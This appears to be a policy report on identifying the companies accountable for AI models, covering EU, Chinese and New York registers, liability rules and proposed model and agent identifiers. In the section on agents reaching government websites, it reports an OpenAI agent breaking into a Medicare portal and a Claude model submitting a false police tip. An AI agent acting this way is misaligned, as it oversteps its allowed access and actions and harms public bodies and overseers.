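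Cursor also offers other companies' models, so the provider can depend on which model the user selects. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, reported that OpenAI would end its supply on November 12 and that Cursor already offered Grok 4.5, which it built with SpaceX's AI business. OpenAI was the provider of its own models, and Anysphere appears to be the provider of Composer 2. The provider of Grok 4.5 is probably the SpaceX company that releases models under the Grok name, but joint development makes that less certain. A complaint about Cursor therefore has to specify the model.

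### What the open-source exemptions remove

Providers of free and open-source models don't have to write technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training content. The EU reasons that publishing the weights, the design and instructions for use already makes a model transparent. The exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk.

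For an investigator, though, published weights don't replace a representative. A foreign developer that is exempt from appointing one may have no address in the EU, and anonymous operators are most likely to be running models from this sort of developer.

A downloadable model counts as open-source in this sense only if its licence lets everyone use, modify and redistribute it without payment, although the licence may require credit to the original developer. The guidelines rule out licences that allow only research or that require an extra licence above a certain number of users. Moonshot requires a separate agreement for Kimi K3 from larger companies that sell access to models, so K3 probably doesn't qualify. The licence for Kimi K2.5 is harder to classify. It requires only that the model's name be displayed, which is a form of credit, but the requirement starts above a certain number of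 users or amount of revenue.

### Rebranding and altering high-risk systems

A different rule applies to finished systems in high-risk areas such as recruitment, education and critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Article 25* page gives the current text, which the EU amended in July 2026. A distributor, importer, deployer or other company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following.

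- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

Under the EU AI Act, a company that puts its own brand on a high-risk AI system takes on the provider's legal duty. A recruitment agency that buys a program for ranking job applicants and sells it as "AgencyMatch" therefore becomes its provider. An employer can also become a provider by setting up an ordinary office chatbot to rank applicants, even without changing the model. If a reseller only rebrands a general-purpose model, however, the duty stays with the model's developer.

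The company that first sold the system stops being its provider in these cases. It must still give the new provider technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and allow access for testing. An investigator who can't get these records from the first company may be able to get them from the new provider, which has a legal right to them.

Contract terms and product instructions can affect each company's obligations. A reseller that adds its brand to a system can agree by contract that another party will carry out the provider's obligations. If the original provider clearly states that its system may not be turned into a high-risk one, it does not have to help a company that does so anyway and becomes the new provider. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission's draft guidance from May 2026 treats a provider as having placed a high-risk system on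 the market if it presents the system as broadly useful without excluding high-risk uses. The wording of the instructions can therefore decide whether the duty falls on the software company or its customer.

These rules have not been tested in practice. The high-risk duties don't apply until December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The meaning of "substantial modification" was also unsettled in June 2026, when the AI Office was writing guidelines on it, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

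### Who pays when an AI product injures someone

The AI Act lets regulators fine companies, but it doesn't compensate victims. They can seek compensation under the new Product Liability Directive, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which covers software as well as physical goods. The directive applies to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. The original text said "after December 9", and the old directive covered only products from before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on December 9 itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed the mistake.

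The injured person only has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, not that a company was careless. The directive sets out who is liable.

1. The manufacturer is always liable. This includes a company that has the product made for it, or that presents itself as the maker by putting its name on the product. The maker of a defective component is liable too, if the manufacturer built the component in or agreed to its use.
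2. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU are liable as well.
3. If there is no importer or representative in the EU, a fulfilment company that stores and ships the product is liable. This will rarely matter for software.
4. If the injured person can't identify any of these parties in the EU, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one of them, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. Some online marketplaces are in the same position.

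A model inside a chatbot would presumably count as a component, so an injured user could claim against both the chatbot company and the model's developer. Either may have to pay the whole amount, but could then recover a share from the other. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it also becomes a manufacturer. It can defend itself by proving that the defect was in a part it didn't change.

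Liability is harder to assign for open-weight models. The directive treats a modification as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorised it, and an open licence allows everyone to modify the model. A claimant could therefore argue that the original developer remains liable for fine-tuned copies. The developer would reply that giving strangers general permission is not control over what they do, and courts will have to decide. The directive excludes software that people develop and supply outside any commercial activity, so the dispute doesn't arise there.

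A company that hides its identity gains less time than it might expect, because the three-year period for suing starts only when the claimant knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to sue normally ends ten years after the product reached the market. Claimants with a plausible case can also ask the court to order the defendant to disclose evidence, such as a log showing which model answered them. If the defendant withholds it, the court must presume that the product was defective. But the duty covers only evidence that the defendant has, so an operator that never kept logs may avoid this presumption.

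Under the directive, people can claim only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. A shop that lost sales because of a faulty chatbot can't claim. A girl in a fake nude image could claim for a diagnosed psychological illness, but not for the humiliation alone.

### The one-month rule and resellers' records

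The rule about distributors gives companies in the middle of a supply chain a reason to know whom they buy from. Suppose a Spanish website sells a health app under the developer's own brand. The website gets the app from a Dutch wholesaler, which gets it from a developer in Singapore. A customer follows the app's advice and ends up in hospital. The wholesaler is liable as the importer because it brought the app into the EU, but the customer has never heard of that company.

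The customer asks the website who supplied the app. If the website names the wholesaler within a month, it is no longer liable as a distributor and the customer can sue the wholesaler. If it can't, the customer can sue the website for the full damage. In a longer chain, the customer can repeat the request at each link, so tracing the app through three distributors would take at most three months. The old directive had a similar rule but gave suppliers a "reasonable time" to answer.

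The directive makes missing records expensive for distributors, though it doesn't require them to keep any. Claims can arrive up to ten years later, so a careful reseller would keep its supplier's name for at least that long. This builds a trail at low cost, because each company needs to know only its own supplier and no authority has to maintain a register.

A white-label reseller sells the app under its own brand and so presents itself as the manufacturer. This makes it liable from the start, and it can't escape liability by naming its supplier, though it still needs the supplier's name to recover any compensation it pays. Claimants are better off than under the one-month rule, because the brand on the product already identifies a company that must pay.

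A distributor can satisfy the rule by naming a shell company with no assets, since nothing requires the supplier to be solvent. The directive also doesn't define how much information identifies a supplier, so a reseller that knows only an email address and a cryptocurrency wallet might claim that it has identified its supplier. The rule's most important weakness is that it affects only resellers that a claimant can find. The anonymous individuals who run most of the shadow APIs that Zhang and colleagues found are unlikely to worry about a legal demand from Spain.

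### Duties on companies or duties on models

Thresholds such as 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations attach duties to particular models. Finn (2026), in *Beyond FLOPs*, calls the choice of which models to cover a preliminary question for every AI policy. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan instead propose attaching duties to the largest developers as companies, using a measure such as spending on AI research and development. They make this argument in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

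They argue, in part, that training compute is an increasingly poor measure of what a model can do, because developers keep finding other ways to improve models. For example, under the Commission's counting rules, a company that trains a small model by distillation, using a larger model's outputs, doesn't have to count the compute used to train the larger one. The small model may therefore be very capable and still fall below the threshold.

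Many risks come from how a company behaves rather than from one finished model. Poor security, careless internal use of unreleased models and weak testing affect everything a developer makes. A duty on the company covers these risks without a new decision for each model. It also spares small firms that train one large model.

Supporters of model-based rules can reply that a model's danger does not depend on who owns it. A small company could release a highly capable model without spending enough to count as a large developer, particularly if it starts from someone else's weights, as Cursor did. A big company might face heavy duties even though its models are harmless.

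Company-based duties make the accountable entity easier to identify, because a regulator can draw up a short list of covered developers in advance and doesn't have to trace a model before it knows whom to ask. The list doesn't help with anonymous modifiers and small resellers, which investigators have the most trouble finding. Company-based duties therefore make more sense as an addition to the provider and modifier tests than as a replacement.

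Attaching duties to companies also gives developers a reason to split themselves up. A developer could put its research in one legal entity and its sales in another so that neither exceeded a revenue threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) addresses this by counting affiliates' revenue toward the threshold. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, directly or through intermediaries.

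California defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer has more duties if it counts as "large", meaning that it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A frontier developer with no revenue still counts as large if its sister company earned $600 million that year selling access to the models. The amended version of New York's law on large AI developers, the RAISE Act, uses essentially the same revenue test.

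The affiliate rule combines companies' revenue but not their compute, so two sister companies might each do part of the training and each stay below 10²⁶ operations. California's definition of a person includes a group acting in concert, which would probably cover this arrangement, but a regulator would have to prove the coordination. The EU's guidelines address the problem more directly by counting development that another company carries out on the provider's behalf as work on the provider's own model. A developer therefore can't avoid its duties by having a subsidiary do the fine-tuning.

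Affiliate rules also depend on what counts as a connection between companies. Under California's definition, a cloud company that owns 30% of a developer is an affiliate only if it controls the developer, and a 30% stake may or may not give it control. The EU's Product Liability Directive is stricter in one narrow case. It lets a small software company agree in advance with a business customer that the customer won't pass liability for a defective component back to it. The size test for this exception includes partner companies, which under EU rules generally means those with a stake of 25% or more. The same 30% investor would therefore count, and could make the software company too large to use the exception.

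## Registers that AI developers and services already have to join

Tracing a company after something has gone wrong is slow, and governments can shorten the search by making companies identify themselves beforehand. China, New York and the EU have all passed such rules. China's have covered ordinary chatbots since 2023. New York's apply to a few of the largest developers from January 1, 2027, and the EU's to high-risk systems from December 2, 2027.

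### China's two routes: filing and registration

China's Interim Measures for generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider must register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people to act together. Officials seem to interpret this broadly, since the CAC's list includes two dictionaries and a model from Gree, which makes household appliances.

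In China, a company that operates its own model needs a national filing, while one whose product only calls a filed model, usually through an API, needs a lighter registration with its local CAC office. *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* (Sabio, 2026), written for AppInChina, a firm that sells help with both procedures, describes them.

| | Filing | Registration |
|---|---|---|
| Typical company | Runs its own model, or its own copy of somebody else's | Calls a filed model without changing it |
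| Who reviews it | The provincial office, then the national one | Mainly the local or provincial office |
| What they examine | Training data, the model's safety and test answers | The application's uses, data flows, output controls and link to the model |
| What the company receives | A filing number | A launch number |

A company building a chatbot for a Shanghai furniture shop can register it locally if the chatbot calls Alibaba's filed model through an API. The company will probably need a full filing if it runs Alibaba's open weights on its own servers, or if it fine-tunes, merges or distills a model. The EU considers how much compute a modifier used, but Sabio's guide mentions no minimum, and even a fine-tuning method that uses little compute can move a product from registration to filing. Every company that complies and runs its own copy of an open-weight model for the public therefore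 gets its own entry, whereas Hugging Face's "base model" field is optional and can be left blank.

Many chatbots are harder to classify because they look up documents in a company's knowledge base before answering. They may still fit the registration route because the model hasn't changed, but Sabio advises companies to ask their local office first.

By October 31, 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 applications, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's announcement for September and October, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The regulator added 133 of these filings and 224 of these registrations in those two months, and subtracting them gives the August totals in the table. The February figures are from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), and the June figures are from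 Sabio.

| End of month, 2026 | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| February | 796 | 481 |
| June | 988 | 598 |
| August | 1,112 | 731 |
| October | 1,245 | 955 |

Registrations grew by 117 in the four months to June and by 357 in the next four. The totals are cumulative, so they don't show how many of these products are still running. They also don't show how many base models China has, because many filings can be based on the same model.

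### What one entry reveals

Sabio lists some of the applications that companies registered in May and June 2026. One is 吃鲸AI (Chijing AI). Its name doesn't show who runs it, but the entry lists the registered entity as Beijing iQIYI Science & Technology Co., Ltd., part of the video-streaming group iQIYI. An investigator can look up that full name in China's company register.

The entry is less helpful for finding the owner. The group's Cayman Islands parent, iQIYI, Inc., has controlled the Beijing company through contracts instead of shares. Many Chinese internet groups do this because the law restricts foreign ownership. Someone who looked only at the Beijing company's shareholders would miss the parent. The LEI database's definition of a parent suits this arrangement better because it depends on whose accounts include the company.

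The CAC also requires applications already on the market to identify the filed or registered service they use by showing the model's name and its filing or launch number, either prominently or on the product-details page. A user can look up the number in the published list to find the company's name within minutes, without fingerprinting, a debug proxy or a court order.

Searching by filing number is more reliable than searching by name. Sabio warns that an official entry may use a technical name that differs from the brand, and that one provider may have separate filings for several models. However, an application can apparently satisfy the rule by showing only the filing number of the model it calls. That number identifies the model's operator, so to find the company that runs the application, a user would have to search the list for the application's own name.

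A displayed number is also reliable only if the company is honest. An operator could copy a number from another product, though anyone who checked the list would see that the names didn't match. An application that registered with one model and later switched to another is harder to notice. Sabio's list of common mistakes includes using a model version that the company's evidence doesn't cover. To find out which model is running, an investigator would still need the statistical tests or the operator's logs.

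### Who is outside the Chinese scheme

Tools that a company uses only for its own research or staff generally fall outside the scheme, so a Chinese bank's internal assistant could influence thousands of loan decisions without appearing on the list. Services sold to a few business customers may or may not be covered, because local officials may differ on what counts as the public.

An application that calls an unfiled foreign model can't use the registration route, even if a Chinese company runs the application. A foreign company that wants to launch a product in China must choose an entity to apply and deal with the local office, so the list may name a local subsidiary instead of the foreign parent.

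The Interim Measures let officials warn a provider, order it to correct a fault and suspend its service if it refuses. Officials can also have a foreign service blocked for breaking the rules, a power that Italy's data-protection authority lacked against DeepSeek. The CAC reported dealing with more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, but that total covers several kinds of violation. Sabio reports that a nationwide campaign in 2026 targets services without a filing or registration. That campaign may explain some of the recent jump in registrations, but there is no public count of companies penalised for failing to register.

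App stores may be more effective than penalties at getting companies to register. According to Sabio, app stores and other platforms may ask for a product's filing or registration details before letting it launch. As with Britain's register of foreign property owners, a company has a strong reason to comply if it can't otherwise do what it wants.

The scheme does much more than identify companies. The Interim Measures require AI output to uphold "core socialist values", and reviewers test a model's answers before its provider gets a number. The record that helps a customer find a company also helps the state control what its chatbot can talk about. A government could, however, require companies to register and display a number without examining their models' output.

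### The producer code inside a file

A number on a product page doesn't help somebody who has only a picture or video that the product made. China covers this case by requiring labels on the content itself, under the *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Cyberspace Administration of China issued the Measures with three other agencies, and they have applied since September 1, 2025.

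The measures require a visible or audible label, such as a caption on an image, and a hidden label in the file's metadata, which is information stored alongside its content. The hidden label must mark the content as AI-generated and include the service provider's name or code and a number for the individual piece of content. The Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), a mandatory national standard (GB 45438-2025), covers the technical details.

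On March 14, 2025, China's information-security standards committee adopted a separate guideline that sets the rules for the provider codes, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guidelines on coding rules*. If a code contains the company's existing registration number, an outsider can identify the company by searching the company register, but if it is a separate number, they need a public list that matches codes to companies. No lookup is needed if the label gives the provider's name.

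The code identifies the company that ran the service, not the person who asked for the picture. If the company kept logs, searching them for the content number might help identify that person.

Hidden labels are easy to lose. A screenshot is a new file without the original's metadata, and some messaging apps strip metadata from pictures. The measures forbid malicious removal of labels and require platforms to check uploads for them. Neither rule affects a person who makes fake pictures at home with an open-weight model, since the software may never add a label. The label is therefore most useful for tracing content from services that follow the rules.

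### New York registers its largest developers

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Section 1428, published by the New York State Senate as *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. As in California, a frontier developer is large if it uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and if it and its affiliates had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, but don't have to file this statement.

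Few companies therefore have to file. Cursor's Composer 2 took a roughly estimated 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, about an eighth of the compute that would trigger the filing requirement. That model therefore wouldn't require its maker, Anysphere, to file, even though Anysphere now has a very rich owner. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also exempts the state's accredited universities when they do academic research.

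The statement must include:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business
- the address of its main office and of each office in New York
- its larger owners
- three contacts, the first of whom must answer questions from government bodies

If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of the developer, a much lower threshold than the usual 25%. It must also list anyone who held that much in the previous five years, which could help identify who owned the developer if the harm happened before a sale. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the statement lists only owners of 50% or more.

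A cloud company with a 30% stake in a private developer would therefore appear in the statement, although the LEI database would usually not list it as a parent. If the developer later sold shares on the stock market, the cloud company would no longer appear in New York's records. Its stake would normally still be public, because American securities law requires holders of more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to disclose their stakes.

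The rules are ambiguous for some companies. Google LLC is a private company with a publicly traded parent, Alphabet, so on a literal reading both rules apply to it. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes in Meta but owns far less than half of its shares. The act doesn't define "beneficially own", so it isn't clear whether Meta would have to list him.

A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information changes materially. For example, if SpaceX had bought xAI after the law took effect, xAI would have had to file a new statement naming SpaceX as an owner. Without these earlier updates, the register would quickly become unreliable, because AI companies often merge and rename themselves.

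The state must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. It is unclear whether the public will also see who owns them. The law withholds only the contact details, which suggests that the rest of each filing could be public, but it does not require the state to publish the full statements. Public access to ownership information matters because American companies no longer report their owners to FinCEN.

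### Penalties and the federal threat

A developer that doesn't file, or doesn't correct false information, can face a civil penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. That comes to $365,000 a year, or about 0.07% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to file. If a developer fails to submit a required document, the attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, counts the disclosure statement among these documents. People harmed by a model can't sue under the act themselves.

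Even these larger sums are small for such companies, but most will probably file because they are well known, can't easily hide, and would be embarrassed by an accusation of operating illegally in New York. The penalty would be far less effective against a foreign developer that publishes its weights online. Making a model available for others to use or copy counts as deploying it, so a large Chinese developer whose weights people download in New York might have to file, but the state would struggle to collect a fine from it.

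New York's register belongs to a new office in the Department of Financial Services called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust). The office hired Marc Gilman as deputy director in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). It opened its registration portal on November 10, with a deadline of January 1 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act on November 17.

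DIGIT can issue regulations and decides what the form looks like, so it could settle the questions about Google, Zuckerberg and the published list. Reports of the office's launch describe the portal and the deadline but mention no regulation on these points.

The federal government may try to stop the RAISE Act. President Trump's December 2025 executive order set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that conflict with federal policy, and Spangler quotes a White House official who objects to "a patchwork of conflicting state laws". By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the task force had sued over the act.

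A bipartisan House draft from June would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Section 1428 would probably be at risk because it applies to companies that develop models. The proposal was still a discussion draft in mid-November, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

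### The EU's database of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to run a public database of high-risk AI systems. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must register itself and the system. The requirement covers uses listed in the act, such as recruitment, education, credit scoring and access to public services. The database excludes AI in medical devices and other regulated products.

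The provider, or its representative in the EU, has to enter:

- the provider's name, address and contact details, and those of any EU representative
- the system's trade name and any other reference that helps to identify it
- its intended purpose, the data it uses and how it works
- whether it is on sale, withdrawn or recalled
- the countries where it is available
- its declaration of conformity, the document in which the provider states that the system meets the law's requirements

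The form has no field for a company-register number, an LEI or the names of the owners. A provider called "TalentRank GmbH" might share its name with a company in another country, so the investigator would have to use the address to tell them apart. Adding a field for the register number would prevent this. Advani and colleagues found the same gap in the British property lists.

The provider fills in its own database entry, and nobody checks it before it appears. For most high-risk uses, the provider also assesses its own system. A national authority may find an error later if it investigates. As one safeguard, public bodies must check that a high-risk system is in the database before they use it.

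Public bodies that use these systems must also register themselves and link to the provider's entry, but private deployers don't have to. The database might therefore show which city council uses a program to assess benefit claims, but not which employers use one to reject job applicants. The public can't see entries for police, migration and border-control systems, and systems for critical infrastructure are listed in national registers instead.

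A provider may conclude that its system isn't high-risk even though its purpose is on the high-risk list, for example because the system does only a narrow preparatory task. The provider must still register the system and explain that conclusion. The Commission proposed dropping this requirement in the 2025 draft of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, but the European Parliament and the member states kept it. That was the right decision if the aim is to trace companies, because otherwise a provider could have removed itself from the database through a judgement that no outsider could see.

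The Omnibus postponed the whole registration duty from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their providers later significantly change their design, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An employer could keep using a program it bought in 2026 for years without anyone registering it.

### The missing list of models with systemic risk

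The AI Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. Providers of such models have had to notify the Commission since August 2025, so it should already have the information. There was still no public sign of the list in early December 2026.

The Commission can leave out confidential information, and the act doesn't specify what each entry must include. Even a list of model names and providers would help. Outsiders can only guess, for example, whether the Commission treats Composer 2 as a model with systemic risk, and whether it considers Anysphere or its new owner SpaceX to be the provider.

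### Getting from the screen to a company

| | China | New York | EU database |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Public AI services and the applications that call them | Large frontier developers | High-risk systems, their providers and public bodies that use them |
| Who checks it | Local and national officials, before launch | DIGIT can penalise false statements | Nobody in advance |
| What the public sees | Product, company and number | A list of developers, possibly with owners | Most of the entry, except for police, migration and border systems |
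| Does the product show a number? | Yes | No | No |
| Can a user find the legal entity? | Usually, if the company complied | Yes for a few well-known developers, but not through the product's name | Yes, if the user knows the system's trade name |

New York's list may add little for somebody who already knows that OpenAI makes ChatGPT. A statement gives the names under which a company does business, which needn't include its product or model names. It could still show which company in a group claims to be the developer. That would have given the lawyers who sued OpenAI and SpaceX in 2026 a starting point.

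From December 2027, an employer in the EU that uses a high-risk AI system on a job applicant will have to tell the applicant so. A rejected applicant can then use the system's trade name to find its provider in the database. However, the notice doesn't have to include that name, whereas China puts the link on the product page. The applicant may have to ask the employer for the name, and the employer may refuse.

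Neither the New York list nor the EU database covers customer-service chatbots, unless a business uses one for a high-risk purpose. A French shopper who gets dangerous advice from a furniture shop's chatbot would have to work through the terms of service, the privacy notice and the company register to find out who is accountable. The AI Act's transparency rules already require providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI system, but the notice doesn't have to name the provider or the model.

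## Proposed identifiers for models, agents and their operators

The registers in China, New York and the EU list companies, products or both. They don't help anyone trace a copy of a model that someone runs at home, or help a website's owner find out whose AI agent has visited the site. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, such as browsing websites or sending payments. Since 2023, researchers, lawyers and GLEIF (the foundation that runs the LEI system) have proposed identifiers for models, for running agents and for the people or companies behind them. Most of these identifiers have not been implemented.

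### Two agents that reached government websites

Early on June 19, 2026, Canberra time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models broke into an Australian government website while researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data.

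OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review of billions of test and training runs. On September 10 the team emailed the public address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Agency staff found the email a day and a half later and confirmed the portal's weakness on September 15. The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learned of the breach nine days after the email. Coker (2026) reported the government's announcement on September 24 in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to June 18, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), probably because it was still June 18 in California.

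The other incident was less serious but similar. Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On July 18 the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, saying it might have information about one of them. A model also submitted forms to another government website, which Anthropic did not name, when it should have stopped before submitting, according to Anderson's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic told the Philadelphia police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

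Each office learned from the developer who was responsible, 83 days after the event in Australia and 81 days after the one in Philadelphia. Each developer was running its own model, so shell companies and resellers did not cause the delay. Neither the web request nor the form carried a mark that pointed to OpenAI or Anthropic. In the Australian timeline, the agency's investigation begins only with OpenAI's email, so the agency might not have read a mark in the server's records until then either. An operator with less to lose than OpenAI might never have sent the email.

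### Registers of models

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly argued in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, a July 2023 commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, that governments knew about the leading models only what companies had chosen to tell them. They proposed a national register for models above a threshold of size and capability, set near or slightly above GPT-4. Developers would have to describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the model itself. The government would keep the details confidential. It would be illegal to deploy an unregistered model or use its services, so a developer's customers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration.

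Companies, securities brokers and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens already register with governments. Criminals probably wouldn't sign up, but registration would separate developers who are willing to follow a simple rule from those who aren't, and police could look harder at the second group.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) worked out the details a year later. Hadfield co-wrote it, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it, so it was not an independent endorsement. A developer would register each qualifying model before public deployment and report basic information about itself, the model's size and training compute, whether the weights are open, and the results of any safety tests. It would confirm or update the entry twice a year. Enforcement would rest mainly on barring other companies from using unregistered models, with fines based on the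 developer's annual turnover as a second measure. The government would not license models or set standards for them.

One of their comparisons is to company registration in the United States, where a company has to name an agent who can accept court papers on its behalf. If a model register copied this rule, a claimant could deliver a lawsuit against a foreign developer to a local address. Indicator expects delivering the papers to be the most difficult step in the Clothoff case. The rule would only work for developers that registered.

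The threshold would need regular review. By November 2025, open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), so a threshold fixed near GPT-4 would by now cover many models that anyone can download. Raising it would reduce the number of entries but leave out older models that people still use. McKernon and colleagues would also let developers group models into families and maintain the details for only the most capable models. That saves paperwork, but the model that caused the harm may be a smaller member of the family without a full entry.

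### A code computed from the weights

In *AI Identification*, Gao, Chen and Rahimi (2026) propose an identifier that combines a hash of the model, which software can check, with a code that people can read. They would store both in a registry on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. They argue that regulators need a reliable way to recognise a model throughout its life, particularly in critical infrastructure.

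To check a model later, a regulator could ask its operator for a zero-knowledge proof, which would convince the regulator that the operator has the registered file without revealing the file. The proof doesn't show that the operator's service is using that file, so a company could keep the registered model and answer customers with a different one.

The framework also measures how far a model has changed since registration, using the Lempel–Ziv Jaccard distance. The method breaks each file into a set of distinct byte sequences and calculates

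distance = 1 − (sequences found in both files ÷ sequences found in either file)

If each file produces 1,000 sequences and they share 900, they have 1,100 distinct sequences between them, so the distance is 1 − 900/1,100, or about 0.18. This is more informative than comparing hashes, but quantisation rewrites nearly all of a model's bytes, so a harmless conversion could look like a major change. Gao, Chen and Rahimi treat the distance as a warning sign, not as a measure of how the model behaves. Their framework is a design on paper, and it has the same weakness as all hashes, which is that one model can exist as many different files.

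### IDs for running systems

A hash is the same for every copy of a file, so it can't distinguish one user's agent from another's. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving a code to each instance, roughly one chat session or one running agent, with one part for the system and another for the instance. The code would come with information such as the system's documentation, past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created the instance or that it created.

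Chan and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent starts several sub-agents, perhaps through different companies, and each one shows its ID to the telephone service. When a victim complains, police get the sub-agent's ID from the call record, follow the links back to the original agent and the company running it, and identify the user from that company's logs. Chan and colleagues admit that police could also trace the agents through their internet addresses, so IDs might only save time in this case.

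An ID also has to resist fraud. Encrypted connections protect it from being altered on its way to the recipient. Digital signatures guard against an attacker who invents an ID and claims that a reputable company issued it. To prevent an attacker from attaching a genuine ID to a different agent, the issuer can tie the ID to each output, much as Content Credentials tie information about origin to a picture. These measures don't ensure that the information in an ID is accurate. Chan and colleagues note that as of April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the original documentation.

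They recommend limited trials of IDs, particularly for agents that move large sums of money or contact people. Services could limit how many requests an agent without an ID may make, but should not block it entirely. Their model is HTTPS, the certificate system that secures websites. It became standard without a central enforcer, largely because browsers warned users about sites that lacked it.

Requiring IDs would be harder for websites that serve people as well as agents. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), ordinary programs don't have IDs, and requiring them for all software could be infeasible. The Medicare portal had a public interface, so it could hardly have refused every unsigned request.

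Scientists, companies and government institutes that met in Singapore in May 2026 adopted "traceable identity" as one of ten principles for managing agents. Under this principle, an agent should have a unique identifier that others can verify, along with credentials that cover only certain tasks, expire, and can't be transferred to another agent. These measures are meant to let others check whom they are dealing with, attribute actions afterwards, and help people intervene when an agent malfunctions. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its web requests, and Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, can verify such signatures. China's internet regulator has called for a central platform where people can look up an agent's developer.

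Signatures on web requests are promising because the software around the model adds them, so they don't depend on the model to identify itself. If OpenAI's internal agents had signed their requests in the same way, the Medicare portal's records would have pointed to OpenAI from the first day. A signature identifies the company that runs the agent, but that company would have to check its own logs to find the customer.

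### An identifier for AI authors

Scientific papers need a different kind of ID, because a journal may have to contact the author years later. *AICID* (Vidal and Monperrus, 2026) proposes a permanent code for each AI system that writes papers, similar to ORCID, the system of personal codes that over 25 million researchers had joined by 2025. Each AICID record gives the model and version and links to the ORCID of at least one human operator, so the journal knows whom to ask if a paper contains invented data.

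Their evidence includes an experiment in which they and a colleague created an AI identity called Rachel, which published more than a dozen papers and was invited to review someone else's work. Journals mostly forbid AI authors, but an editor can't enforce that rule if the AI looks like a person in every database.

An early version of AICID is online, which puts it ahead of most of the other proposals. Its link to a person is weak, because someone can register with ORCID by confirming an email address. Vidal and Monperrus report that AI identities have obtained identifiers in existing systems for researchers. An AICID could therefore point to an ORCID record with no real person behind it. The operator also decides whether a new model version needs a new AICID, so one AICID might cover several different systems.

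### Linking an agent to a company

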